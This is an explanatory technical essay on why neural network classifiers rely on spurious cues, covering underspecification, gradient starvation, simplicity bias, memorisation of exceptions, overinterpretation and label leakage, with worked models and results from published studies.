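The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, but the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict which copies would do well on damaged ones, so a developer could not have identified those copies with the usual test.

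An experiment with BERT comes closer to testing reliance on a particular cue than damaged pictures do, since those test general robustness. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained five copies of BERT and fine-tuned each of them 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. For a range of professions, they then checked whether each of the 100 networks rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The networks matched human similarity ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between a network's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

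Networks with similar scores on the ordinary test therefore relied on the stereotype to very different degrees. Even the lowest correlation was well above zero, so changing the seed affected the strength of the association but never removed it. Underspecification explains how training can end with the wrong rule, but not why so many networks err in the same direction.

### One signal and one cue

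A model with only two weights is enough to show one cause. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The intended signal $x_s$ always equals $y$. The cue $x_c$ is five times as large, and it equals $5y$ in 95% of the examples and $-5y$ in the other 5%. The model computes $w_s x_s + w_c x_c$ and answers with the sign of the result. Its margin on an example is

$$m = y\,(w_s x_s + w_c x_c),$$

which is positive when the answer is right. The model is a logistic regression, so its loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$.

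Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. With a step size of 1, each step is

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\; y\,x\right].$$

The fraction determines how much each example counts. It is close to 1 for an example the model gets badly wrong and close to 0 for one it gets right by a wide margin.

If both weights start at zero, every margin is zero and every fraction is ½. The average of $y\,x_s$ is 1, and the average of $y\,x_c$ is $0.95 \times 5 - 0.05 \times 5 = 4.5$, so the first step gives $w_s = 0.5$ and $w_c = 2.25$. The margin is then $0.5 + 11.25 = 11.75$ when the signal and the cue agree, and $0.5 - 11.25 = -10.75$ when they conflict, so the model gets the conflicting examples wrong. After one step, the model always follows the cue and is 95% accurate, although the signal is always right.

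The cue wins because of its size. After the first step, a cue of size $s$ that is right with probability $p$ outweighs the signal if

$$s^2(2p-1) > 1.$$

For $p = 0.95$, this means any $s$ above about 1.05. Training would favour a cue 6% larger than the signal, but not one of the same size.

Size in this model stands for a more general property, availability, which is how easily a network can pick up a feature. The survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues, drawing on work by Hermann and colleagues, contrasts availability with how predictive a feature is. Networks tend to rely too much on features that are highly available but less predictive. In a photograph, a large area of green may be more available than the outline of a cow, even if the outline is more predictive.

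Further training of the two-weight model reverses the result.

| Steps | Signal weight | Cue weight | Margin where they agree | Margin where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 11.75 | −10.75 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.25 | 6.96 | −5.56 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 3.21 | −1.21 |
| 24 | 1.87 | 0.36 | 3.67 | 0.06 |

After the first step, an example in which the signal and cue agree counts for only about 0.000008 in the next update, while a conflicting example counts for almost 1. The 5% of examples that conflict therefore determine nearly the whole update and reduce the cue's weight. By step 24 the model classifies every example correctly. With further training, the signal's weight keeps growing while the cue's weight settles at $\tfrac{1}{10}\ln 19 \approx 0.29$, so the cue influences the answer less and less.

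This correction depends entirely on the conflicting examples. If the cue were right every time, each update would raise the two weights in the ratio 1 to 5. However long training lasted, the model would misclassify every later conflicting example.

### Memorising the exceptions

A large enough network can also memorise the conflicting examples. Every photograph contains details that no other photograph shares, such as a particular arrangement of leaves. The network can learn the right label for each conflicting photograph from those details and keep using the cue for everything else.

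The two-weight model can be extended to show this. Suppose there are 100 training examples, 5 of them conflicting, and give each example a private detail of its own with a separate weight $v_i$. The model can now fit all the examples in many ways. As Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain, gradient descent on the logistic loss then tends towards the solution with the largest margin relative to the size of its weights. Up to scale, this is the solution of

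$$\min\; w_s^2 + w_c^2 + \sum_i v_i^2 \qquad \text{subject to } m_i \ge 1 \text{ for every training example.}$$

If the private details have size 10, the solution has $w_s \approx 0.18$ and $w_c \approx 0.14$, and the private weights make up the difference on the conflicting examples. The model classifies all 100 training examples correctly. But a new example has private details that were not in the training data, so only $w_s$ and $w_c$ affect the answer, and a new conflicting example gets a margin of $0.18 - 0.71 = -0.53$. If the private details have size 1, memorising requires much larger weights. The solution then has $w_s \approx 0.95$ and $w_c \approx 0.01$, and the model classifies new conflicting examples correctly.

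Developers often try to correct an imbalance by giving rare groups more weight in the loss. In this model, this changes the early steps of training but not the solution it approaches, because every example must have a margin of at least 1 whatever its weight.

Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern with real pictures. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men, so gender is a cue for hair colour. In Waterbirds, researchers pasted waterbirds mostly onto water backgrounds and land birds mostly onto land backgrounds. On both datasets, Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups equally in the loss and varied the size of the model.

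| Dataset and model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error on the test |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, small model | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | 42.4% or more |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model. The large models classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified most new ones.

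According to the researchers, training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. A network that uses the cue has to memorise only the exceptions to it, whereas one that uses the signal has to memorise every example in which the signal is too unclear to give the right answer. The signal is always clear in the two-weight model but often unclear in photographs, so training on photographs favours the cue even more strongly.

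Two simulations support this account. Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 training examples in which a cue matched the label 90% of the time, and again found that larger models did worse on the worst group. When the researchers replaced the cue with noise, or made it match the label only half the time, larger models did better.

They then discarded pictures from the larger groups of CelebA until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the smallest network trained on all the data. Its average error was about the same (11.1% against 11.3%). The exceptions were now as common as the examples that fit the cue, so relying on the cue and memorising the exceptions no longer reduced how much the network had to memorise.

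The proof is narrower than the experiments, covering only a linear model with added noise features. It requires, among other conditions, that exceptions make up at most one in 2,001 examples. Under these conditions, a model with enough noise features has an error of at least two-thirds in the worst group, while a model without noise features can keep that error below a quarter.

Memorisation also cannot be the whole cause of reliance on cues, because small models did badly on the worst group too under ordinary training, in which every example counts equally. It does explain why giving more weight to the exceptions helps a small model but fails in a large one.

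### When learning one feature stops the learning of another

In the two-weight model, an example that the cue already classifies correctly by a wide margin hardly affects the next update, so the model learns little about the signal from it. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) describes this effect in neural networks. When a network learns one feature faster than the others, examples with that feature soon contribute little to the gradient, and too little remains to learn the other features. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for the way frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

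Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane, using two almost identical arrangements of the points. In the first, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the second, the points were shifted slightly, which left a small gap between the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate.

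Longer training, a different optimisation method, a different architecture and several standard techniques against overfitting all failed to change this. Since the horizontal coordinate already separated the training points, a more complicated boundary would have reduced the loss very little. The experiment shows that a small change in the data can determine whether a network learns a second feature. It does not show that the network made a mistake, because both boundaries fit the data.

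Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested which feature a network uses when any of several would be enough to classify the data. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes with that feature alone. The simplest feature needs only one threshold, with low values in one class and high values in the other. For a more complex feature, the classes alternate in five or seven bands as its value increases.

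The researchers trained three kinds of network on inputs that contained one simpler feature and several more complex ones. They then randomised some features in the test data so that those features carried no information about the label. When they randomised only the simplest feature, the AUC fell to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. When they randomised all the others instead, the AUC stayed at 1.0. The networks had used only the simplest feature, and adding more complex features did not change this.

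When a task is underspecified, the data allow several rules. Simplicity bias, the preference for simpler rules, explains why training repeatedly produces the same kind. A cue such as a patch of colour, a single word or a metal token is often simpler than the property the designers care about.

"Simple" is harder to define for a photograph or a sentence. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work relied on partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are far smaller than those that classify photographs. Without such a definition for large networks, researchers may call a feature simple just because a network learned it.

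### A proof that the cue can suppress the signal

In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the simplest feature was always right, so a network lost nothing by ignoring the rest. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a cue that is sometimes wrong, in a network that has to discover a more complex signal. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all either $+1$ or $-1$. The label is

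$$y = -x_1 x_2,$$

so it is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ and $-1$ when they match. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR for short. Neither number reveals anything about the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third number, $x_3$, is the cue. It equals the label in a share $1-\lambda$ of the examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. All the other numbers are random.

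The network has one hidden layer of $p$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x).$$

LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each update from a batch of examples rather than the whole collection. In their analysis, every batch is new, so the network never trains on the same example twice and cannot memorise examples in the way Sagawa and colleagues describe.

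Their theorem describes what happens as $d$ grows, provided that $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ and that the step size, batch size, number of units and starting weights lie within certain ranges. For a large constant $C$, with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$, training reaches a point where

$$\text{accuracy where cue and label agree} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy where they conflict} \le d^{-C}.$$

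The network's answer then almost always matches the cue, whether or not the cue is right. By that point it has seen about as many examples as a similar network needs to learn XOR without the cue, or more, so the failure is not due to a lack of examples from which to learn the signal.

The proof follows training through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each unit's weight on the cue comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight $a_j$, so that every unit pushes the answer towards the cue.
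2. The weights on the cue then grow exponentially. The weights on the signal also grow, at a similar rate, but the initial push they get is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. For inputs with 10,000 numbers, that is a factor of 100.
3. Once the cue produces large margins on most examples, the updates to the signal shrink exponentially as those margins grow. The signal hardly develops for the rest of the training period that the theorem covers.

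The last phase is a form of gradient starvation, proved here for a nonlinear network. The cue is learned first, and its growth can then hinder learning of the signal.

The condition on $\lambda$ limits how far the result applies. It means that the conflicting examples become a vanishing share of the data as the inputs get longer, whereas many real datasets have a fixed share, such as 5%. In the third phase, the weight on the cue changes at each step by approximately

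$$\eta\, w_{\text{cue}}\left(1 - \lambda - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar\gamma$ is the average margin that the cue produces. The expression is zero when $\bar\gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which is 2.94 for $\lambda = 0.05$. Beyond that point the conflicting examples outweigh the rest and the weight on the cue shrinks. The same thing happened in the two-weight model, where the first step took the margin far past this value and later steps reduced it.

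In simulations with a large enough fixed $\lambda$, the network learned the signal around step 500 but also kept the cue. Some units specialised in the signal and others in the cue. Last-layer retraining, a repair method that changes only how a network weighs its existing features, assumes this separation. For a fixed $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar provide these simulations and a calculation for one idealised unit, but no proof for the whole network.

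Li and colleagues also observed a late recovery of the signal in a network trained on pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to tell digits below 5 from the others, and the cue was the digits' colour, red or green. It learned the colour quickly at the start of training and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. Adding random noise to the pictures increased the reliance on colour, and using smaller batches reduced it.

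They also argue theoretically that training on the whole dataset at once favours the cue, while training on small random batches favours the signal. They assume that the network already contains a separate part for each feature, so they do not explain how those parts arise. Small batches also do not always prevent reliance on the wrong cue, since networks trained in batches made many of the errors in the earlier experiments.

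### Which layers are responsible

These theories treat the network as a whole or give it a single hidden layer, but the networks that classify photographs have many. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured where in these networks reliance on a cue arises. They fine-tuned four kinds of image network on three datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs to which they added a faint handwritten digit in one corner. They made a clean version of each dataset, in which the cue was unrelated to the label, and a skewed version, in which the cue nearly always matched the label. They tested every network on clean pictures.

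When the cue was most common and the digit clearest, the skew raised the test error of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from 4.3% to 25.3% on CIFAR-10, from 2.1% to 18.2% on Waterbirds and from 5.9% to 19.4% on CelebA.

To find which layers caused the increase, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks and trained networks in which some blocks learned from clean data and others from skewed data. They measured two things:

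- **Encoding of the cue.** The early blocks learn from clean data and the later ones from skewed data. If the error is lower than in a fully skewed network, the early blocks of the skewed network must have made the cue easier to use.
- **Forgetting of the signal.** The early blocks learn from skewed data and the later ones from clean data. If the error is higher than in a fully clean network, the skewed early blocks must have lost information about the signal.

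The researchers moved the dividing line one block at a time to calculate how much each block added. The table gives these shares for ResNet-18. A share can be slightly negative because of random variation or because the block weakens a cue.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 11% | 26% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 7% | 12% | 19% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
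| Encoding, CelebA | 1% | −3% | 9% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 19% | 76% |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 29% | 67% |
| Forgetting, CelebA | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 16% | 80% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the cue and deep layers mostly forget the signal. The claim about deep layers holds across their experiments, but the claim about shallow layers depends on the cue and the network. In a vision transformer, which compares patches from all over the picture, the second and third blocks did 80% of the encoding of the digit in the corner. But on CelebA, where the cue was a person's gender, the fifth block did about 60% of the encoding in all four networks. A more abstract cue seems to require deeper layers, so it is safer to say that encoding comes before forgetting.

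The word "forgetting" may also overstate the loss. The sixth block is a single layer that adds up the features from the earlier blocks to produce an answer, and it accounts for between 67% and 88% of the forgetting across all the networks and datasets. Under this measure, that means a network with five skewed blocks and a last layer trained on clean data avoids that share of the extra error. The skewed network therefore still contained most of the information about the animal or the hair colour, but its last layer made too little use of it.

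## Is it a mistake to use patterns that people cannot see or would ignore?

People can recognise most of the cues described so far, such as grass, a metal token or the word "not", and decide whether a classifier should use them. Networks may also use patterns that mean nothing to people. If such a pattern predicts the label on new pictures as well as it did in training, using it is not obviously a mistake.

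Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) argue in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that using such patterns is a mistake. They say that a classifier overinterprets a picture when it finds strong evidence for a category in a region where a person sees nothing relevant. Unlike memorised details, these patterns recur in the test pictures, so a held-out test does not reveal the problem.

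### Confident answers from a few pixels

Carter and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a picture that is enough to produce the network's answer. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to category $c$ for the picture $x$. Let $x_S$ be the same picture with every pixel outside the set $S$ masked, which here means replaced by the average value over all the pictures. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set $S$ for which

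$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a level of confidence that the researchers choose, such as 0.99. They find the set by backward selection, which resembles the input reduction that Feng and colleagues used on text:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and record the network's confidence in its original answer without that pixel.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss leaves the confidence highest.
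3. Repeat until every pixel is masked, keeping a record of the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

Each picture in CIFAR-10 has 1,024 pixels and belongs to one of ten categories, such as ships, cats and trucks. For pictures that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the sufficient subsets looked like scattered coloured dots and contained 22 to 26 pixels on average, depending on the network.

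To test whether these dots reflect a regularity in the data, Carter and colleagues reduced every training and test picture to the last 5% of its pixels to survive backward selection, about 51 per picture. They trained new networks on these reduced pictures and, for comparison, trained others on 5% of pixels picked at random.

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
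| Full pictures | Full pictures | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full pictures | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Full pictures | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Four people classified 100 of the test pictures at three levels of masking. They got 19.2% right with the selected 5% of pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. People score about 94% on full pictures. The comparison favours the networks somewhat, because backward selection picks pixels that are useful to a network. People might have done better with pixels chosen for them, such as points along an outline.

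Backward selection would need about four billion evaluations for a single ImageNet picture, so Carter and colleagues devised a faster version that uses gradients to mask 100 pixels at a time. They applied it to Inception v3, another convolutional network, and kept 10% of the pixels.

| Trained on | Tested on | First answer correct | Correct label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pictures | Full pictures | 77.2% | 93.5% |
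| Full pictures | Selected 10% | 73.9% | 83.4% |
| Selected 10% | Selected 10% | 71.4% | 83.7% |
| Random 10% | Random 10% | 64.5% | 85.4% |

The sufficient subsets often lay near the edges of the picture, away from the object. They included the plate and table for a pizza, some bamboo for a giant panda, and the sky for a traffic light. People can recognise bamboo and sky, so these examples are closer to the background cues in ImageNet-9 than to meaningless dots. In MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem". According to the article, developers might need to train networks on objects with uninformative backgrounds.

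The position of the pixels is weak evidence, however, because it depends on the search. On CIFAR-10, the pixels selected for ResNet20 lay mostly along the bottom edge, but they moved towards the centre when Carter and colleagues changed how the search breaks ties. The faster search favoured the edges on CIFAR-10 too, although the original search did not. Carter and colleagues reply, correctly, that every subset is sufficient, whichever search finds it. But a picture may contain many sufficient subsets, and finding one does not establish that the network relies on it when given the whole picture.

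### Does the selection give away the answer?

The accuracy of the retrained networks has a different weakness, because a network chose which pixels to keep and its choice may itself indicate the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can happen. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a program masks the object, a new network can get every answer right from the position of the masked area without seeing the object.

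Rong and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the label, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked picture. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information about the label that someone who already knows the mask gets from the visible pixels. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the masked picture. If all the masked pixels have the same colour, anyone can read the mask off the picture, so the third term is close to zero. All the information the mask contains about the label then counts towards the new network's accuracy.

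Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks from common attribution methods, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

The same reasoning applies to backward selection, although their masks were not made that way. As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels that support the category the network predicted rather than the correct one. This prevents the selection from revealing the correct label when the network is wrong. But the selection can still reveal the prediction, and ResNet18's predictions are right 95% of the time. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a method which learns to select features can encode its prediction in the choice, using very few features. With ten categories, one pixel would be enough, since a program could keep a pixel in the first row for "ship",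 in the second for "cat" and so on. Backward selection is not designed to encode the prediction, but it keeps pixels because they support the network's answer, so different answers should lead to different selections.

Some of Carter and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. They trained each kind of network on the pixels that the other kinds had selected.

| Network that selected the pixels | Its accuracy on full pictures | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
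|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The accuracy depends mostly on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which one learned from them. A ResNet20 scores 92.5% when it trains on full pictures but 94.9% when it trains on only the 5% of each picture that a ResNet18 selected. On blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures, the same change raises its accuracy from 69.4% to 75.1%, which is also ResNet18's score. The selected pixels cannot contain more information than the full picture, so the improvement must come from ResNet18's selection. Selection could also help by removing distracting pixels, but that would not explain why ResNet20's accuracy becomes so close to ResNet18's.

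*Don't be fooled* (2023) found a similar excess when it tested explanation methods that select features for a particular label. A network given only the selected features did better than one given all of them, and the paper concludes that label leakage was the main cause. The ImageNet results contain a related sign, since selected pixels gave a better first answer than random ones but a slightly worse top five. When Inception v3 misclassifies a picture, it selects pixels that support the wrong answer, which could push the correct label out of the top five.

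Carter and colleagues also showed the pixels selected by one network to other networks trained on full pictures. One ResNet18 classified its own selections with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18 scored 25.8% on them, ResNet20 scored 29.2% and VGG16 scored 27.5%. This seems to support the leakage objection, because if the pixels showed something typical of ships, other networks that recognise ships should often have recognised it too. Carter and colleagues instead conclude that each network relies on different predictive patterns among the many in the data. The other networks may also have scored poorly because masked pictures were unfamiliar to them. Networks trained on full pictures scored only 10% on random pixels, although those pixels contain enough information for 51% accuracy. The poor transfer is consistent with all three explanations.

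The random subsets are the best evidence that leakage does not fully explain the networks' accuracy. Their pixels were chosen at random, so the choice carries no information about the picture. Networks still learned to classify about half the CIFAR-10 pictures from 5% of the pixels, and 64.5% of the ImageNet pictures from 10%, so scattered pixels must contain a lot of information about the category. These results don't show that people would find the pixels meaningless. Carter and colleagues did not test people on random subsets, and a tenth of an ImageNet picture is about 8,900 pixels, roughly as many as in a complete 95-by-95 picture.

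The leakage objection to Carter and colleagues' experiment seems to be unpublished. It is an inference from the results of Rong and colleagues, who do not mention Carter and colleagues' paper. Leakage could explain up to 44 percentage points of ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, the gap between its accuracy on selected and random pixels, but only about 7 points of Inception v3's first-answer accuracy on ImageNet.

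A direct check would be to train a network on the shapes of Carter and colleagues' masks alone. Another would be to select the pixels with a method like the one proposed in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), which reveals features in rounds and bases each choice only on the values already revealed. Its choices therefore cannot encode the label or the hidden features. If new networks still scored near 95% when given only 5% of the pixels, selected this way, the objection would fail.

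The objection also doesn't affect one of the original findings, because it involved no retraining. Networks trained on full pictures gave answers with 99% confidence on a few dozen pixels. This may partly reflect overconfidence on unfamiliar input, which Feng and colleagues blamed for similar behaviour on text. Carter and colleagues tested this by adjusting ResNet18's confidence to match its accuracy more closely. Its sufficient subsets grew only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture. Subsets were also smaller for pictures the network misclassified than for those it got right, even though it was less confident about the misclassified ones. This links small subsets to errors but does not show that the subsets cause the errors.

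What replaces the missing pixels also matters. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that networks tend to label a photograph "maze" or "crossword" when scattered squares of it are masked. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, fill the removed areas with blurred and distorted content from the same picture. They report compact regions that are sufficient for classification and that people can interpret, and these regions differ between kinds of network. But the blurred content still shows the rough layout of the scene, so the selected region needs to supply less information than Carter and colleagues' dots did.

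### Patterns that are real but invisible

The case for treating patterns that people cannot see as evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A typical adversarial photograph looks unchanged to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alteration often works because it changes a pattern that does predict the label.

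They consider a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and treat a feature as a function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst small change $\delta$ that an adversary can make:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

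A non-robust feature helps to predict the category, but small changes to the input can make it misleading. Suppose each of 1,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter than a neutral value in one category and 0.01 darker in the other, with random variation of 0.1. No one would notice this pattern, and a single pixel identifies the category only 54% of the time. The sum of all 1,000 identifies it 99.9% of the time, because the random variations largely cancel out. If an adversary shifts every pixel by 0.02 in the wrong direction, which no one would notice either, the sum is wrong 99.9% of the time.

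Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features help to classify ordinary photographs:

1. They took a training picture, such as a cat, and picked another label at random, such as "dog".
2. They altered the picture slightly until a trained network answered "dog". It still looked like a cat.
3. They labelled it "dog" and did the same with the other training pictures.
4. They trained a new network on this collection, in which nearly every picture looks mislabelled to a person.
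5. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10 the new network scored about 63%, compared with 95% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, the new label was always the next one on the list, so the visible content of the pictures consistently matched the wrong label. The network trained on those pictures still scored about 44%.

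This experiment is better evidence for invisible predictive patterns than the retraining on selected pixels, because the test pictures were unaltered and no network had selected any part of them. A trained network produced the alterations in the training pictures, so information could have leaked from it to the second network here too. But that information would have helped the second network on the test pictures only if the same patterns also occur in ordinary photographs.

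On this view, the network has done what its designers asked, since ordinary training does not require patterns to be visible to people. Designers who want a classifier to ignore such patterns have to build that requirement into the training. But this may not prevent overinterpretation. Carter and colleagues examined a network trained to resist adversarial changes and again found sufficient input subsets that looked meaningless.

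Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, agrees that these features can be predictive, but says they might be either properties of the objects that people have overlooked or artefacts of the way a network processes its input. He compares such artefacts to a lens flare, which comes from the way light interacts with the camera and is not part of the scene. A photographer who understands this can use the flare to work out where the sun was, rather than mistaking it for an object.

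We cannot answer Buckner's question from predictive accuracy alone. In the pooled data that Zech and colleagues collected, the traces that hospitals leave across their X-rays predicted pneumonia well, but those traces came from the equipment and image processing rather than the patients' lungs. Such a pattern is reliable only as long as the process that produces it stays the same.

### Single words as evidence

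In text, a similar dispute concerns words that everyone can see. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in tasks requiring real understanding of language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable reviews, but negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse its effect. They therefore say that the word by itself should reveal nothing about the label. They call a task a competency problem if, for every feature $x_i$ and every one of $K$ labels,

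$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{K}.$$

Data that meet this condition force a classifier to combine words, because no single word helps. To find the words that violate it, Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test. If a word occurs in $n$ examples and a share $\hat p$ of them have a certain label, when the expected share is $p_0 = 1/K$, the test computes

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

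The word "sleeping" occurs 108 times in SNLI, 88% of them in contradictions. This gives a $z$ of about 12, far more than chance would produce. As a dataset grows, the test flags smaller deviations. A word with 34.3% of its uses in one class, instead of 33.3%, has a $z$ of 0.2 if it occurs 100 times, but 6.7 if it occurs 100,000 times. In a large enough dataset, almost any common word would therefore count as an artefact.

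Eisenstein replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* with a small artificial grammar, which he uses to show that a correlation with the label and an effect on the label can each occur without the other. The same point follows from an invented set of 1,000 reviews that each call a film "good", "bad", "not good" or "not bad".

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 450 favourable | 50 unfavourable |
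| "Bad" | 450 unfavourable | 50 favourable |

The word "good" fails Gardner and colleagues' condition because 90% of the reviews containing it are favourable, while "not" passes because half of the reviews containing it are. Yet both words are relevant, since replacing "good" with "bad" or removing "not" changes the correct label every time. A developer who looked only at the correlations would suspect "good" as much as a director's name that happens to appear mostly in favourable reviews, although only the name is irrelevant.

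To satisfy the condition, half of the reviews would have to contain "not", far more than in ordinary writing. Balancing the reviews this way may still be a sensible way to build a test, because a classifier that looks only for "good" and "bad" scores 90% on the original reviews and 50% on the balanced ones. But the condition is too broad as a definition of error. Eisenstein argues that nearly every word will correlate with some label, so people have to use their knowledge of the subject to decide which correlations are likely to cause failures.

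### Backgrounds as legitimate evidence

Knowledge of the subject also suggests that a background can be good evidence. Suppose the animal's shape is perfectly clear in 80% of pictures and unreadable in the rest, perhaps because the animal is far away. A classifier that ignores the background and guesses in the unclear cases is right 90% of the time. Another uses the background only when the shape is unreadable. If a share $q$ of the animals stand on their usual background, whether or not their shape is clear, its accuracy is

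$$0.8 + 0.2q .$$

This gives 99% accuracy when $q$ is 0.95, 90% when backgrounds are evenly mixed, and 81% when $q$ is 0.05. Using the background this way helps whenever more than half of the animals are on their usual background. The grass rule from the first section, which lets the background override a clear shape, beats ignoring the background only when $q$ is above 0.9. Using the background does harm mostly when a classifier gives it weight despite having better evidence.

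Real networks show a similar trade-off. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) fine-tuned a vision transformer so that its attribution maps put less weight on the background. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.5% to 80.3%, but accuracy on pictures of objects in unusual positions and settings rose from 35.1% to 42.2%. The original networks had classified a lemon on grass as a golf ball, and a tank under overhead cables as a tram. Without the part of the training that discouraged use of the background, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 81.5% and accuracy on the unusual pictures rose only to 39.7%.

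The effect varied considerably between categories. The researchers think this is partly because some objects are harder to recognise without their context. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) likewise cites a finding that removing spurious features can lower accuracy and affect some groups more than others. A developer whose pictures will keep coming from the same source may reasonably accept some reliance on the background.

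### When does each side call a cue an error?

The positions rest on different criteria, so the same cue can be an error under one and acceptable under another.

| Position | Using a cue is an error when |
|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues | people see nothing relevant in it, even if it predicts the label on test data |
| Ilyas and colleagues | the designers require resistance to small changes and the cue lacks it |
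| Buckner | it is an artefact and users mistake it for a property of the object |
| Gardner and colleagues | it is a single feature that predicts the label without its context |
| Eisenstein | the correct label does not depend on it and the correlation is likely to break |
| Defenders of context | conditions have changed, or it overrides clearer evidence |

The criteria mostly agree about the hospital's traces in an X-ray, at least once the network moves to a new hospital. They disagree about patterns that people have never noticed but that the condition itself produces. Suppose a mutation slightly changes the texture of a tumour, and a network detects the change although no pathologist can. This would count as overinterpretation under Carter and colleagues' criterion, though it might be a discovery.

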